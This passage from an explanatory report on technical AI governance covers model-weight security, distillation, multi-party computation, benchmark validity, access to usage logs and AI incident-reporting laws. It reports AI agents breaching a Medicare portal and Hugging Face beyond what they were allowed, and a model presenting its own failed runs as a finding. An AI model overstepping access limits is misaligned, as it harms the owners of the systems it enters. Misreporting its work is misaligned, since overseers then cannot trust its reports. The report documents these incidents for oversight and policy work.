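### Theft and copying

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's filters and monitoring. A company may guard its public API well and still leave the weights exposed on its internal systems. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have taken research-related intellectual property from at least two frontier AI companies, and they suspect many more cases.

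The think tank RAND set out five security levels for model weights in 2024. A company at the lowest level can keep out amateurs. The third level is meant to stop criminal groups and insiders, and the fifth to withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. Reuel and Bucknall likewise want building, hardware and software protections against outsiders and staff.

One possible defence is to release the keys to a model's weights only to machines that can prove they are running approved software. Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs published such a design in June 2025, calling it "just a sketch of our research". A special chip records each stage of a server's start-up, and a key server checks the record before releasing the keys. The design would make it harder to steal weights through altered software, but would be less effective against an employee who misuses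 an approved system.

A developer can copy much of a model's ability without its weights by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models for this purpose. Encryption and enclaves cannot prevent distillation, because the developer receives the answers as a customer. The provider has to detect suspicious accounts or reveal less in each answer, and either measure can inconvenience honest researchers.

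Verification can leak a model's weights. Each Sable proof reveals a little about the underlying computation, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would expose a closed model's weights. A busy service could issue that many in a day, so Solberg recommends the current version of Sable only for models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights, but a single commitment covers only about 16 million requests.

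Unlearning and tamper-resistant models, also on the agenda, would limit the harm from a model that has escaped its developer's control. Unlearning is meant to remove particular knowledge from a trained model, but researchers struggle to confirm that the knowledge is gone. For example, a model may retain knowledge in another language after researchers have removed it in English. Tamper-resistant models are meant to make harmful fine-tuning difficult or very expensive while still allowing useful changes, and the agenda calls for more evidence that they work in practice.

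### Sharing control of a model

Several parties can also divide a model so that none of them can run it alone and a thief would have to steal every party's part. This could suit countries that want to build an AI system together without trusting any one country to keep it.

Secure multi-party computation makes this possible by splitting each weight into shares. Suppose one weight is 7 and three parties hold the shares 12, −9 and 4, which add up to 7. For a public input of 2, each party multiplies its own share by 2 without revealing it. The results are 24, −18 and 8, which add up to 14, the same as 7 × 2. If the shares are properly randomised, even two parties who pool theirs cannot work out the weight, because the missing share could be any number.

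Real networks are harder to run this way. If the parties announced the total of 14, anyone who knew the input could divide by 2 and discover the weight, so the parties have to keep intermediate results in shares through all the layers. Some steps also don't work on separate shares. For example, many networks replace negative numbers with zero. This should leave 14 unchanged, but if each party applied the rule to its own number, they would get 24, 0 and 8, which add up to 32. To get the right result, the parties have to exchange masked messages. They also have to do this when the user's input is secret, because each party must then combine its share of the weight with shares of the input that others hold. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) attributes much of the overhead of multi-party computation to this communication.

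Reuel and Bucknall cite work from 2019 to 2023 in which even the best encrypted systems ran about 100 times slower than normal. At that rate, an answer that usually takes five seconds would take more than eight minutes, and an hour's work by an AI agent would take over four days. FlashProve has a similar overhead, but a provider can send the answer first and prove it later, or prove only some answers, whereas multi-party computation makes every user wait.

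Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers, is also slow. The parties could instead each hold a different part of the network, but one of them might then be able to retrain the missing parts. Enclaves would probably be the fastest option. Each party could check which program the enclave was running before uploading anything, but all of them would have to trust the chip and whoever had physical access to it.

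## How can the effects of AI in use, and the field as a whole, be tracked?

An auditor with full access to the right model can still misjudge how it will affect people. Those effects depend on what users ask, how far they trust the answers, and who checks the work afterwards, none of which is covered by testing the model alone. "Open Problems in Technical AI Governance" therefore calls for evaluations of downstream impact, meaning a system's effects on users and society once it is in use.

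### What a test score leaves out

Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures the concept it is meant to measure. For example, the benchmark MMLU is meant to assess a model's knowledge and understanding with exam questions, but it is unclear how much a correct answer shows about understanding. Ecological validity is the extent to which test results hold in real use. A test with construct validity can still lack ecological validity. For instance, a test based on tidy case notes might measure medical reasoning well but not predict how a model copes with a patient who forgets to mention the main symptom.

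Users of a benchmark often cannot tell how good it is. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviews benchmarks made by others. In October 2026 it rated one as verified and three as flawed, and found too little information to judge another four (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

Epoch's own tests show how far benchmark scores can diverge from performance at work. Its Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on this index, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #195*). Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that when Epoch gave the two models tasks from its staff's ordinary work, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. None of the six models tested met the standard Epoch expects of its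 employees.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round in which Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and checked each result against the requirements for a human employee. The two best models met an average of 65% of the requirements, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

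Eleven tasks from one organisation are a small sample, and Epoch both set the standard and marked the work, so the exact size of the gap between two models means little. The more informative result is that the models at the top of the index all fell short of the standard. Hong and colleagues suggest this is because benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade and developers sometimes train models for the benchmark. The models did better on clearly defined tasks than on those that required judgement.

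Even good performance on a real task may have little effect on what an organisation produces. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. They did not use non-adopters from the same year because many might have been using AI privately. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended.

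| Measure of output | Level after adoption (1 = no change) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits therefore rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between the two at 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. Suppose that AI output x and human effort h count equally at a single stage. The stage then produces

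(½x⁻³ + ½h⁻³)^(−1/3)

where the exponent −3 comes from 1 − 1/0.25. If x and h both start at 1, the result is 1. Doubling x raises it by 21%, but even an unlimited amount of x raises it by only 26%, because people still have to review and release the code.

Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four marketplaces they examined, but no increase in total use of new apps during their first three months. The extra apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet, and the data cannot distinguish between these explanations. The study also leaves out software that companies build for internal use. Still, estimating AI's effect on the software people use from the number of commits would have given a badly wrong answer.

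Reuel and Bucknall suggest measuring how closely benchmark scores track results in use, and building tests with longer conversations and realistic simulated environments. They also value experiments with human subjects, which show what people can do with a model's help. All of these cost more than a fixed list of questions. Testing across languages is also expensive, but models are known to differ in safety and ability between languages.

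### Who can see how people use AI?

Demirer and colleagues knew when each developer had adopted a tool partly because they had internal usage records from Microsoft, which owns GitHub. Researchers without such records have to infer AI use from its traces. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) describes a classifier trained to recognise AI-written code and applied to more than 30 million commits by about 160,000 developers. The paper estimates that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States and that it had raised quarterly output of code by 3.6%. This method relies on programmers publishing much of their code, so it can't be used to track private uses of AI, such as asking a chatbot about an illness or a divorce.

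Reuel and Bucknall want researchers to have access to user logs, which record what people asked and what the system answered. Researchers could use these logs to study conversations directly, write tests that resemble real use and look for patterns across society. Courts may also need logs when someone blames an AI system for harm, and Goyal and colleagues point to a wave of lawsuits over chatbots.

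Privacy is the main obstacle. Removing names from a log is not enough, because users paste in their CVs and describe their families, employers and medical histories. "Open Problems in Technical AI Governance" suggests looking to two other fields for solutions.

Researchers using OpenSAFELY, a British platform for research on patient records, write their code using dummy records. The platform runs the code on the real records where they are stored, and gives the researchers the results but not the raw records. It also publishes what they have done. An AI company could run approved studies of its logs in the same way. This would be harder than with health records, which are partly standard codes. Chat logs are free text, so someone would have to check that a summary did not repeat a user's secrets.

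The European Union's Digital Services Act legally requires very large online platforms to give independent researchers access to data, whereas OpenSAFELY imposes no such duty. Reuel and Bucknall note that the requirement has been difficult to put into practice. Privacy technology makes it safer for a company to share logs, but a company that expects embarrassing findings has little reason to share its logs voluntarily.

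It is also unclear who should provide the data. Suppose a bank builds a customer assistant on another company's model. The model's developer may hold the text of the conversations, but only the bank knows whether a customer then missed a payment. A study of the assistant's effects would need both. By releasing the conversations, the developer might also reveal how the bank's product works. "Open Problems in Technical AI Governance" suggests the two companies could analyse their records jointly through secure multi-party computation, but somebody would still have to decide which company must answer a researcher's request.

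### What companies have published

According to the agenda's 2025 text, no model provider was known to have made its interaction data, or privacy-preserving metadata about it, widely available. The claim about metadata was already out of date when the journal version appeared that April. In February 2025, Handa and colleagues at Anthropic had published *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, based on about four million conversations with Claude. Software sorted the conversations by the work task they resembled, and Anthropic released each task's share of the conversations in a dataset anyone can download.

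OpenAI followed in September 2025 with *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji and colleagues. They had a language model classify messages from about a million conversations, so that no researcher had to read them. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% in June 2025. *Working with AI*, by Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft, is a similar study of 200,000 Copilot conversations, also published in 2025.

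These studies show why data from one company is not enough. Computer and mathematical tasks made up 37% of the Claude conversations, but programming made up only about 4% of ChatGPT messages. The categories and units differ, and the ChatGPT study covered only consumer accounts, but much of the gap is probably because the two companies have different customers.

Outsiders can check parts of this work by recalculating totals from Anthropic's tables or by trying OpenAI's published classification instructions on public conversations, as Chatterji and colleagues did to compare the classifier with human judges. But outsiders cannot check whether the sample represents all users or whether the company left out an awkward category, and they cannot investigate their own questions, such as how often people in distress receive dangerous advice. The companies have supplied useful metadata, but not the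 independent access to logs that impact assessments require.

### Incidents that stay out of sight

"Open Problems in Technical AI Governance" also calls for monitoring the AI field as a whole. Part of this work is developing better threat models, which set out step by step how a system could lead to harm and where a policy could interrupt the process. Researchers have produced many lists of AI risks but few detailed threat models. Records of real incidents can show which steps happen in practice.

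The OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy countries) and the Partnership on AI (a group of companies and civil society organisations) have both set up databases of AI incidents. These rely on news articles, so they miss incidents that the press doesn't report. They also often lack technical details, such as which model was involved and which safeguards were running, which makes it hard to work out what caused an incident.

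AI incidents can remain hidden for months. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government was not told until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". A database built from news reports could hardly have recorded the breach before even the government responsible for the portal knew about it.

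Two American states have passed laws that require developers to report some AI incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger to life. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Paypers, in *New York RAISE Act* (2026), reports that it will apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and require them to report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

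How a law defines an incident matters more than its reporting deadline. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but Goyal and colleagues report that this did not trigger California's reporting requirement. They say the law covers only death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The break-in caused no known deaths or injuries, and it began during a cybersecurity test. The law's threshold for catastrophe is also high, at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

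SB 53 counts some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls as incidents, but excludes evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior". That exclusion arguably doesn't cover OpenAI's test, which was meant to measure hacking ability, not to see whether agents would escape. Even if a regulator agreed, the deception would have to show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. New York's shorter deadline would apply only if the incident met that state's own definition.

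There is a reasonable case for defining reportable incidents narrowly, because developers run huge numbers of agents and a duty to report every broken rule could make the serious cases hard to find. But incidents that do little damage can reveal a weakness before it causes a disaster, and the Hugging Face break-in was a clear example. A state could require developers to report serious incidents urgently and lesser ones in regular batches.

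Neither state's law would have solved Australia's problem. Developers report to state authorities, not to the organisation whose systems an agent has entered. The deadlines also depend on the developer noticing the incident, so a company with poor monitoring may not report it for months.

"Open Problems in Technical AI Governance" also asks what technical information an incident report should contain. A regulator would need at least the model version, the agent's tools and permissions, and the safeguards in place. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach showed that transcripts matter too. California keeps incident reports out of public records and, from 2027, will publish only anonymous, combined information each year. This may encourage candour, but outside researchers will not get the details they need to study causes.

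Even if every incident were reported, regulators would need usage data from developers to calculate the rate of incidents. If reports double while use triples, for example, the rate has fallen by a third.

### Forecasts, energy and supply chains

For forecasting, Reuel and Bucknall suggest measuring trends, projecting them forward and checking how accurate the projections were. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter is doubling every nine months, or growing about 2.5-fold a year. Capacity is easier to project than ability. Fable 5.2's record score exceeded Epoch's earlier trend for reasoning models. Economic effects are even harder to forecast, because output may not rise in step with ability, as with the software releases.

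Estimates of AI's environmental impact depend heavily on what researchers count. *Measuring the Environmental Impact of Delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025), by Elsworth and colleagues at Google, estimates that a median text prompt to the Gemini app uses 0.24 watt-hours of energy. Counting only the active AI chips, as some earlier estimates had done, gave 0.10 watt-hours. The higher figure includes other processors, idle machines and the data centre's overheads, but still excludes training. The median is also a poor guide to the longest requests, which may use far more energy. Google did not publish the number of prompts, so outsiders could not calculate the total. The agenda also proposes counting water for cooling and the mining of materials for chips.

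Supply chain mapping identifies who provides each part of an AI system and where it ends up. Governments can use these maps to enforce export controls, and courts can use them to decide which company is liable for a fault. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Reuel and Bucknall call for better mapping partly because import records can miss smuggled chips. Knowing where a chip is also isn't enough to tell who uses it, because a company can rent computing power in another country over the internet.
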